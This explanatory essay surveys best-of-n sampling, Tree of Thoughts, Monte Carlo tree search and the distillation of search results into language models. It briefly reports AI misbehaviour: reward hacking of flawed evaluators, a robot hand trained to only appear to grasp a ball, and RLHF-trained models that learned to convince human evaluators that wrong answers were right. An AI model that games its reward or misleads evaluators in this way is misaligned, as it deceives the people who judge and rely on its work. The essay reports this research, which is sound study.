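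Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked at right-or-wrong tasks more closely. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. With few candidates, the averages of the two groups mostly decide this. With many, the extremes do, and the group whose scores vary more will have the more extreme ones. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. For bell-shaped scores with means μ and standard deviations σ, the wrong answers catch up at about

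n* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²]

Suppose correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is 1.25, the turning point is at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, the turning point is at about seven, so a modest difference in spread can determine whether a large n helps or hurts.

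Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

The amount of comparison data sets another limit. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain in true quality can be at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

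where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of the possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, harder selection can't add anything. Since K is roughly ln n − 1 for best-of-n, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fitted the smallest proxies about as well. The returns are poor under either fit. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

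### Proposed corrections

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's worth. The highest bidder has usually overestimated its value and pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. They prove, under fairly general assumptions, that as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of outputs can therefore search for the single peak and use that n.

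They also studied soft best-of-n, which picks an output at random with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5 per cent of outputs. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ improved true quality by about 10 per cent over ordinary best-of-n.

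Setting λ or n this way requires some access to true quality, which the developer lacked. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a better but more expensive judge. This is practical if such a judge exists, but the result is only as good as that judge.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. It discards candidates that score below a cut-off and picks among the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cut-off, so no single very high score can decide the outcome. They prove that, with a suitable setting, the rule achieves the best possible error and that a larger n cannot push quality below a guaranteed level.

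The experimental gains were mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with 8,192 candidates and a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimism by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned its setting but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same general principle in another way and reports that accuracy on GSM8K keeps improving as n grows, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rises and then falls.

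Yano and colleagues instead stop early. After at least 32 candidates, their program splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats these as the correct and wrong answers, and estimates n*. It stops generating if the low group's scores vary more than the high group's and the number of candidates has passed n*. The method doesn't need correct answers to learn from. Early stopping improved accuracy and saved computation where best-of-n had been getting worse, but it didn't improve accuracy elsewhere. The estimate also depends on the high-scoring answers being correct, and tasks such as writing a poem or an essay may have no correct answers.

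Over-optimisation also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports it in models that control robots, where an evaluator scores candidate actions for safety and task progress. Soft best-of-n with 75 candidates helped a little, but no setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of evaluator error.

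These methods limit the damage from the evaluator's errors, usually by selecting less aggressively, but they don't give it new information. A better evaluator would let the program benefit from more candidates.

### Whether people over-optimise too

A person's judgement is also an imperfect score, so the winner's curse applies to Loom users. On average, the continuation that looks best is slightly worse than it looks. Reading only a few candidates limits the effect at each fork, because taking the best of five moves the output by at most ln 5 − 4/5 ≈ 0.81 nats.

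But, like bits, these limits add up over a session. Twenty such choices allow up to 16 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 29 million finished texts. Gao and colleagues found that KL is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods, so this comparison is rough. Still, a user with a weakness for confident, graceful prose can keep a little more of it at each fork, whether or not the argument is sound.

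The closest evidence comes from training. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that language models trained with a reward that imperfectly reflected correctness became better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right. When only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, were rewarded, correctness improved but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing even when the answers were right.

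The danger may be smaller in Loom than in training, because training can give a model new persuasive habits, while a person choosing branches can only pick from what the model already writes. There seems to be no study of whether texts from long branching sessions become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

People can also correct themselves during a session. A reader who notices that the last ten pages sound impressive but have little content can go back to an earlier fork and choose by a different standard. A reward model gives the same text the same score until developers retrain it on new comparisons.

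## Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search lets a program choose among unfinished passages, as a Loom user does. Some versions can also return to branches they left earlier. A selector's mistakes compound from step to step, so the results of a tree search are limited by how accurately it scores unfinished text.

### The four choices in Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known tree search for language models. The idea came from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who in the 1950s began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. To apply the method to a new task, a developer has to choose what counts as a step, how the model proposes steps and scores partial results, and in what order the program explores the tree.

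Yao and colleagues call a step a "thought". It should be small enough for the model to write several good and varied candidates, but large enough for an evaluator to judge. A whole book is too long for the model to keep coherent, and a single token is usually too short to evaluate. In their experiments, a thought was a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a short plan for a piece of writing.

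The program can get candidates for the next step by sampling several times from the same prompt, as in best-of-n. This suits long steps such as paragraphs, because independent samples are rarely the same. Short steps would often repeat, so the program instead asks the model to list different options in one response. Sharon (2026) warns in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that a post-trained model's list often has less variety than independent samples, a narrowing that Loom users call mode collapse.

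The same language model also scores the partial solutions, using a different prompt and no extra training. It can try a few quick continuations of each one, then rate it separately on a scale from 1 to 10 or with a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". If an absolute rating is difficult, as with the coherence of a passage, the model can compare several candidates and vote for the best. The program can repeat the prompt and combine the answers, which takes more computation.

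Yao and colleagues tried two standard methods for exploring the tree. Breadth-first search advances all the surviving branches by one step, keeps the best b and discards the rest for good. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it is complete or its score falls below a threshold, then goes back to the parent and tries the next candidate. Depth-first search is closer to what a Loom user does.

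### A game of 24, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each thought is one operation, after which the program records the numbers that remain. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose these first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
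| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: 4 × (9 − 3) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The evaluator receives only the remaining numbers. It labels each set three times, and the program keeps the five best candidates. A good evaluator would label 10, 13 and 13 "impossible". From 4, 4 and 10, the model might then propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The first pair can't make 24, but the evaluator should label the second "sure", because 4 × 6 = 24. After that multiplication, the model writes out the full solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

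Without a search, the model commits to a first operation before anything checks it. In the experiments, about 60 per cent of the model's step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first operation, which is just three words, such as "4 + 9".

Yao and colleagues ran their tests in May 2023 with GPT-4, then the leading model. They collected 1,362 games from a website that ranks games by how long people take to solve them, and used those ranked 901 to 1,000.

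| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Step-by-step answer | 4.0% |
| Most common of 100 step-by-step answers | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with the model told when it was wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 step-by-step answers | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one branch | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five branches | 74% |

The often-quoted rise from 4 to 74 per cent compares a single attempt with a search that generates about 80 times as much text. A fairer comparison is with the best of 100 step-by-step answers, which took about 6,700 tokens per game, while the tree search took about 5,500. The search still cost more, at 74 cents per game against 47. This comparison even favours best-of-100, because Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of the 100 answers was right, which is the highest score that any method of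 choosing among those answers could reach.

If every game had the same 4 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would have solved 98 per cent of the games. The attempts solved only 49 per cent, so success must have been concentrated in some games and very rare in others. The tree search solved many games that 100 independent attempts would probably have missed.

However, the game has at most 3,888 possible sequences of operations (36 first operations, 18 second and 6 third). An ordinary program can check them all almost instantly, so the game doesn't need a language model. The experiment tests whether a language model can guide its own search.

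Judging a position in this game is also fairly easy. When Yao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to score GPT-4's proposals, the success rate fell from 74 to 64 per cent. It fell to 31 per cent when GPT-3.5 made the proposals and GPT-4 scored them, and to 19 per cent when GPT-3.5 did both. Proposing good steps was therefore the harder part in this game, but for an essay or a research idea, judging may well be harder.

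### Writing and crosswords

The writing test was closer to what people do in Loom. GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of those sentences. The program had GPT-4 write five plans and vote five times for the best, then write five passages from that plan and vote again. GPT-4 then graded passages for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Over 100 sets of sentences, the average score was 6.19 for direct answers, 6.93 when the model planned first and 7.56 for the tree search.

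GPT-4 both selected the passages and graded them, so the higher grade could partly reflect its own preferences. Some of the researchers therefore compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tree-search passage in 41 pairs and the planned passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equal. A split at least this uneven among the 62 decided pairs would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

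It is less clear that the tree search caused the improvement. Asking GPT-4 to revise a direct answer up to five times raised its average score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree search's average. Because the procedure has only one planning step, it also amounts to choosing the best of five options twice, and Yao and colleagues did not compare it with choosing the best of several finished passages.

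The crosswords needed a deeper search. Each of the 20 puzzles had a five-by-five grid and ten clues. The model suggested words and rated its confidence in each, and the program filled in the most promising one. The model then judged whether each remaining clue could still have an answer that fitted the letters. If any clue seemed impossible, the program abandoned that branch and backtracked. Tree of Thoughts got 60 per cent of the words right and solved four puzzles, while step-by-step answers got under 16 per cent of the words right.

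A version without backtracking got only 20 per cent of the words right, but it was also limited to 20 steps instead of 100, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

The crosswords also show how a faulty selector wastes good branches. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it contained an obsolete word, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the program reached the correct grid in four puzzles, including three it had failed to solve before. But it submitted the correct grid only once, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5 per cent, because it spent more of its steps on bad branches. The program also chose badly among the grids it had reached when pruning was on. A perfect choice would have raised the number of solved puzzles from four to seven.

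Classical search theory explains why a false "impossible" is so costly. A*, a standard algorithm from the 1960s, ranks partial solutions by

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* is guaranteed to find the cheapest solution. Calling a solvable grid impossible is an extreme overestimate. Sharon points out that neither g nor h has a natural definition for text, so a search guided by a language model's opinion loses the guarantee.

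Yao and colleagues estimated that their method could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single step-by-step answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the running cost at about 100 times. The extra computation improved accuracy only slightly on tasks GPT-4 already did well. Accuracy rose from 86 to 90 per cent on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and from 82 to 83 per cent on 100 questions that mostly required factual knowledge.

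### Monte Carlo tree search

Breadth-first search drops a branch after one bad score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) treats that score as a first estimate and corrects it with later results. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006, in work on board games, and it became famous through AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sharon finds that developers of language-model searches tend to choose MCTS or depth-first search for long chains of reasoning.

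The program makes many passes through the tree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each pass into four phases. In selection, the program starts at the root and uses a rule to pick one branch at each fork until it reaches the edge of the explored tree. In expansion, it adds one or more new continuations there. In evaluation, it estimates how good the new position is. In backup, it uses that estimate to update the average value of every branch along the path back to the root.

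To evaluate a position, early game programs used rollouts: they played the rest of the game quickly, often with random moves, and recorded who won. With text, a rollout means letting the language model finish the output and checking the result, which takes a lot of compute. AlphaGo's successors replaced rollouts with a neural network that predicts the result. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) does the same for text, reusing a network that developers had already trained during reinforcement learning to predict reward.

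*Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) keeps a visit count n and a total value W for each branch. When a pass returns the estimate v, the backup adds one to n and v to W, and the branch's new average is Q = W/n.

The selection rule has to balance branches with good averages against branches that the program has hardly tried. The classic rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári's work in 2006. It picks the branch a with the highest value of

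UCT(a) = Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of visits to the branch, N is the total number of visits to the branches at that fork, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program visits the branch and grows slowly as it visits the others.

Suppose c = 1, branch A has had three visits with an average value of 0.6, and branch B has had one visit with a value of 0.5. Then N = 4 and ln N ≈ 1.386.

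A: 0.6 + √(1.386/3) ≈ 1.28

B: 0.5 + √(1.386/1) ≈ 1.68

The program explores B although its average is lower. If the new visit returns 0.3, the backup lowers B's average to 0.4. A then scores about 1.33 and B about 1.30, so the next pass goes to A. The formula in Weichart (2025), *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divides by 1 + n(a), which avoids dividing by zero for an unvisited branch. With that formula, the first scores would be about 1.19 for A and 1.33 for B, and the program would still choose B.

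UCT has to try every branch at least once or so, which is wasteful if there are thousands. PUCT, the rule used in AlphaGo's successors, adds a prior P(a), a first guess at how promising each branch is:

PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule to work by Rosin in 2011, which researchers at DeepMind later refined. In a text search, the prior can be the probability that the language model gives to a continuation. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the scores in the example are

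A: 0.6 + 0.8 × 2/4 = 1.0

B: 0.5 + 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.7

so the program returns to A. With equal priors of 0.5, A would score 0.85 and B 1.0, and the program would explore B. A poor prior can therefore keep the search away from a good branch for a long time. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), which applies MCTS to writing computer code, notes that PUCT's performance depends heavily on the quality of the language model's probabilities.

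Weichart writes that the inventors of PUCT seem to have found the formula by experiment. Grill and colleagues later showed that it approximately solves a definite problem, which is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximise

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (k + N)

where k is the number of branches. The first part rewards the program for choosing branches with high values. The second part penalises it for moving away from the prior, as measured by the KL divergence that also describes best-of-n. For two branches and c = 1, the weight λ is 0.33 after four visits, 0.10 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. A short search stays close to what the language model would have written anyway, and a long one increasingly follows the evaluator. If the evaluator is flawed, the risk of over-optimisation should therefore grow with the number of passes, as it does with n in best-of-n.

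### Scoring single steps

Many reward models score finished answers, but a tree search needs scores for unfinished ones. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), researchers first developed these models extensively for mathematics, and the main difficulty was getting reliable labels for the steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong, but that takes a lot of expert time.

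The 2024 method Math-Shepherd gets the labels from rollouts. A language model completes the partial solution several times, and the label depends on how often it reaches the known correct answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight rollouts per step and compares two kinds of label. If two of the eight succeed, the soft label is 2/8 = 0.25, while the hard label is 1 because at least one succeeded. A process reward model trained on many such labels learns to predict them, so the search doesn't need new rollouts at every fork.

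Labeling the training data for a process reward model still requires repeated rollouts. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 completions to label. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) proposes labeling steps without repeated rollouts, and reports that the resulting models judge steps better than those trained on rollout labels.

Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of a step's chance of success. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the soft label will typically be off by about 18 percentage points. If a correct step on a hard problem leads to the answer only 5 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts fail in about two cases out of three, and the step gets a label of zero.

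More rollouts would reduce this noise, but the labels would still depend on the model that generates the rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a model that rereads its own work can correct an earlier mistake. The rollouts then succeed, and the faulty step gets a high label. The label measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from that point, which is useful when the same model is doing the search but less useful for deciding whether the reasoning so far is correct.

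The review reports that rollout labels can be less reliable than labels from human annotators or a language model judge, although keeping only the labels on which several methods agree can improve them. Scoring steps still appears worthwhile in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on one benchmark, switching from feedback on final answers to feedback on steps helped a verifier about as much as training the model with eight times the computation, though they had little confidence in any single such estimate.

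Rollout labels also require a correct answer to compare with. An essay has none, so a program that searches over essays has to rely on human labels or a language model's evaluations.

### Why the most likely text is not the best

A search program can score each continuation by the probability the language model already calculates for it, but searching for the most probable text tends to produce the same phrase repeated over and over.

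A model learns from its training text that a phrase that has appeared three times in a row will probably appear again. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, until every token in the loop has a probability close to one. Ordinary prose keeps introducing less predictable tokens, and each of them lowers the probability of the whole text.

Suppose each token of ordinary prose has a probability of 0.15. A passage of 100 tokens then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸². Suppose a second passage consists of one ordinary ten-token sentence written ten times. Its first copy has a probability of about 10⁻⁸. The first repetition is surprising, so let each of its tokens have a probability of 0.01, which multiplies the total by 10⁻²⁰. If the remaining 80 tokens have a probability of 0.95 each, they multiply it by about 0.017. The repetitive passage therefore has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, roughly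 10⁵² times that of the ordinary one.

Plain sampling rarely produces this passage, because ordinary passages are so numerous that one of them nearly always comes up instead. A search for the highest probability looks for such exceptions. Scoring the whole passage instead of one token at a time doesn't help, because the whole passage scores very well in this example. Developers can forbid repetition, but the search would still favour commonplace text, whereas a Loom user often keeps a continuation because it is unexpected.

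PUCT uses the model's probabilities more safely. They influence which branches the program tries first, while a separate evaluator scores those branches. Tree of Thoughts also separates a branch's score from its probability, since it prompts the model to evaluate a partial solution instead of measuring how probable the text was.

### Wider or deeper

Each position in a board game has a fixed number of legal moves. A language model can write a different continuation every time it runs, so a fork in a text has no inherent number of branches. Most versions of MCTS for language models set the number in advance, often at around five.

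In *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), Misaki, Inoue and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI present a method called adaptive-branching MCTS. Each node is a complete answer, such as a computer program, with a score between 0 and 1 that records, for example, the share of tests it passes. At each node, the search algorithm decides whether to go wider, by generating another answer from the same starting point, or deeper, by giving the model an existing answer and its test results and asking for an improvement.

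The program chooses by Thompson sampling. It uses the scores so far to estimate a range of likely results for each option, including the option of generating something new. It then draws a random value from each range and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw. This has the same effect as the uncertainty bonus in UCT. The program doesn't need rollouts because it can score each answer directly.

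Misaki and colleagues tested three versions on programming problems (LiveCodeBench and CodeContest) and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. With GPT-4o and 128 model calls per problem, the success rates in per cent were:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (best-of-n) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
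| Repeated revision of an answer | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| MCTS with five branches per fork | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| Adaptive-branching MCTS | 38.7–39.1 | 40.2–40.6 | 12.3–14.0 |

The adaptive method had the best average rank across these tests and a second set run with DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, it beat repeated sampling on the programming problems by only one to three percentage points. Repeated sampling did better on ARC-AGI with both models, and the adaptive method overtook it there only with a larger budget of up to 512 calls. Ordinary MCTS did worse on average than repeated sampling.

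Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a further test on 120 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with up to 250 model calls per puzzle. With OpenAI's o4-mini, repeated sampling found correct answers to 23 per cent of the puzzles and the adaptive search to 27.5 per cent, a difference of about five puzzles. A version of the search that could also choose among three models at each step found correct answers to more than 30 per cent. In one case, two of the models used a wrong answer from o4-mini to reach the right one.

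These figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. When the three-model program had to choose two answers to submit, its success rate was 19.2 per cent. It had found the correct answer to many more puzzles, but it scored each answer by how many worked examples it got right, and an answer can reproduce all the examples and still have the wrong rule. Misaki and colleagues say the method is limited by its need for a reliable evaluator.

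### From human operations to automated ones

Sharon describes a division of labour that makes these systems easy to compare with Loom. One program manages the tree and selects the next branch to explore. The language model only proposes or scores continuations, and keeps no memory of other branches. In Loom, the person manages the tree and evaluates the continuations. The data is also similar, because Sharon defines a state as the whole sequence of steps from the root, which is what Loom sends to the model.

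| What a Loom user does | Automated counterpart |
|---|---|
| Decides where to fork | A step size that the developer sets, or a rule based on token probabilities |
| Asks for more continuations | Expansion, with a fixed or adaptive number of branches |
| Chooses a continuation | A score or a vote |
| Abandons a branch | Pruning, or fewer visits |
| Goes back to an earlier fork | Depth-first search and MCTS |
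| Rewrites a passage | Partial: a request to the model to revise its answer |
| Merges two branches | Partial: detection of duplicates, or recombination of answers |
| Adds words or facts of their own | None within the search, apart from feedback such as test results |
| Decides that the text is finished | A test for a correct solution, or a limit on steps or cost |
| Changes the aim | None |

A program and a writer also merge branches for different reasons. In the Game of 24, doing 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4 leaves the same numbers as doing them in the opposite order. A search program can recognise this and avoid exploring the same position twice, whereas a writer combines branches because they differ. Some evolutionary search methods similarly recombine answers, but Misaki and colleagues note that it is often hard to define how to combine two answers.

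Stopping is easy to automate if the program can recognise a solution. Sharon separates this test from the score, since a promising partial result is not a finished one. A game of 24 ends when the expression equals 24. A story has no such test, so the program stops when it uses up its budget or reaches a set length, even if the story is unfinished.

Asking the model to revise its output can replace some of the user's editing, especially when a test shows what went wrong. But the model revises using only what it already knows and what the feedback contains. A Loom user can add a detail about something that happened that morning, which search could not have supplied.

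Tree of Thoughts and MCTS both keep a fixed goal during a search. MCTS averages scores over many passes, which makes sense only if the scoring standard stays the same. If a branch began a good essay different from the planned one, a Loom user could keep it, but the program would give it a low score as a continuation of the planned essay and abandon it.

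## Training the results of search into the model

A tree search starts from scratch each time someone runs it. A program that used 100 model calls on one problem will use another 100 on a similar problem. To avoid repeating this work, developers can train a model on the outputs that the search selected, so that it produces similar outputs without searching, a process called distillation.

### The loop

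The developer collects prompts and has the model write many outputs for each, by plain sampling or by tree search. A program keeps the best outputs, the developer trains the model on them, and the improved model writes the outputs for the next round. AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, learned board games this way. Its tree search found better moves than the network's first guesses, training brought the guesses closer to those moves, and the next search started from the improved guesses.

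The effect of selection compounds with each round of training. Suppose the program keeps the best of n outputs and training reproduces the selected outputs perfectly. An output of the new model then has a uⁿ chance of falling below percentile u of the original model's outputs, because all n candidates must fall below it. A second round raises this to the power n again, giving u^(n²). After k rounds, the model's outputs are distributed like the best of n^k original outputs. Three rounds with 16 candidates each are equivalent to taking the best of 4,096 original outputs, but the model generates only 48 outputs per prompt.

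Real training is less exact, but the calculation shows why the loop is attractive and why a flawed evaluator is more dangerous here than in ordinary best-of-n. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, if the true quality of the outputs a reward model selects peaks at about 150 candidates, selection would already be making outputs worse in the third round.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used one such round in building R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a partly trained version generated candidates, and the developers kept the best. They then added examples that involved no reasoning and trained the model on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.

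A developer can also train a model on the record of a search, including its dead ends, because finished solutions don't show how to recover from a wrong turn. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models* (2024) builds such records by using the steps of a known solution as landmarks. Training on them improved the model's own search on arithmetic puzzles and code repair.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

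Most of R1's reasoning ability came from a method without an explicit tree. As the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model wrote 16 complete solutions to each question. A program then checked them, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code on test cases. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each solution an "advantage" relative to its group:

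Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The reward rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting. Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of the 16 solutions are right, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a right solution counts for more when it is rare.

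If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries gets a right answer in only 1.6 per cent of its groups of 16. The method therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller base models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve results on its main mathematics test, so the company had to move to larger models.

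DeepSeek first applied the method directly to a base model, which produced R1-Zero. During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

DeepSeek kept reward models out of this stage because it had seen models learn to exploit them. It did need them to train R1 on requests without a checkable answer, such as writing. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, since longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

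### Search inside a chain of thought

As training went on, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and the model checked its work and tried alternatives more often. DeepSeek shows one attempt at an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

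This is a form of search inside one long text, or chain of thought. The model proposes a step, judges it, abandons it and returns to an earlier point without a separate program managing a tree. In Tree of Thoughts, the developer decides how large a step is and when to give up on a branch, whereas here the model has learned to make those decisions because the solutions in which it made them well ended in right answers more often.

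Unlike an abandoned branch in Loom, a failed attempt stays in the model's context, so the model can take the mistake into account when it tries again. But the mistake can also influence what follows, and every abandoned attempt uses up part of the length limit.

The word "wait" is a visible sign of this behaviour, but choosing when to reconsider and what to write next seems to matter more than the word itself. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with a version they had trained with GRPO. On AIME problems, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Inserting such words into the base model's text by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's choices.

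### DeepSeek's unsuccessful tree search

Before settling on this approach, DeepSeek tried two of the methods from the previous section, process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists both as unsuccessful but gives no figures. It adds that the failures don't show that either method can't produce a good reasoning model.

DeepSeek had three objections to process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned evaluator is open to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the added computation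 and complexity.

DeepSeek's MCTS experiment followed AlphaZero's loop. The developers prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged reasoning steps, searched over them with the help of a value model (a network that predicts how promising a partial answer is), and trained both models on the results. Text offers vastly more possible continuations than chess offers moves, so they limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guides every step of the search, and it is difficult to train one that can make fine distinctions. AlphaGo's value model kept improving, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text. DeepSeek concluded that MCTS can help a finished model when paired with a good value model, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remained a challenge.

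Ayush Tambde, who posts as at2005, tried AlphaZero's loop again in *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026). PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. It limits how much each update can change the model. According to the post, as quoted in the digest *Applying Tree Search Techniques to Language Models*, DeepSeek had trouble because it chose UCT instead of PUCT as its selection rule. Tambde credits this diagnosis to the researcher Finbarr Timbers.

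A Korean summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, gives the details. Tambde used Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. He started with the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but MCTS and GRPO gave nearly the same results there. He then moved to Countdown, a game similar to the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers to reach a target. Each node of the tree was a reasoning step, because branching at single tokens wasted effort on choices such as whether to write "but" or "however". Several search processes explored the same tree at once, and a temporary penalty steered them onto different paths.

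Rewarding only exact answers made training unstable, so Tambde gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 2 · min(|t − p| / t, 1)

where t is the target and p is the number the model reached. With a target of 50, an answer of 45 earns 0.8 and an answer of 25 earns 0. The final test counted only exact answers. The distilled model, without any search, was right in 11.3 per cent of attempts. A model trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, reached 8.4 per cent, best-of-n 7.7 per cent, and the model before reinforcement learning 3.1 per cent.

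So the loop can work, at least for a very small model on a puzzle that suits search, but it is unclear whether it is efficient. In an online discussion, at2005 acknowledged that MCTS uses more computation than GRPO to produce each training example, and nobody answered a reader who asked how undistilled MCTS compares with best-of-n on an equal budget.

The results also don't test the diagnosis, because none of the models compared used UCT. DeepSeek doesn't name the selection rule in its passage on MCTS. PUCT could plausibly have eased the first obstacle by trying the language model's most likely continuations first, but it would not have improved the value model. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues give another reason for doubt in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They found that AlphaZero-style search with PUCT became less accurate on GSM8K and the Game of 24 as its budget grew, and they replaced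 PUCT with a different rule.

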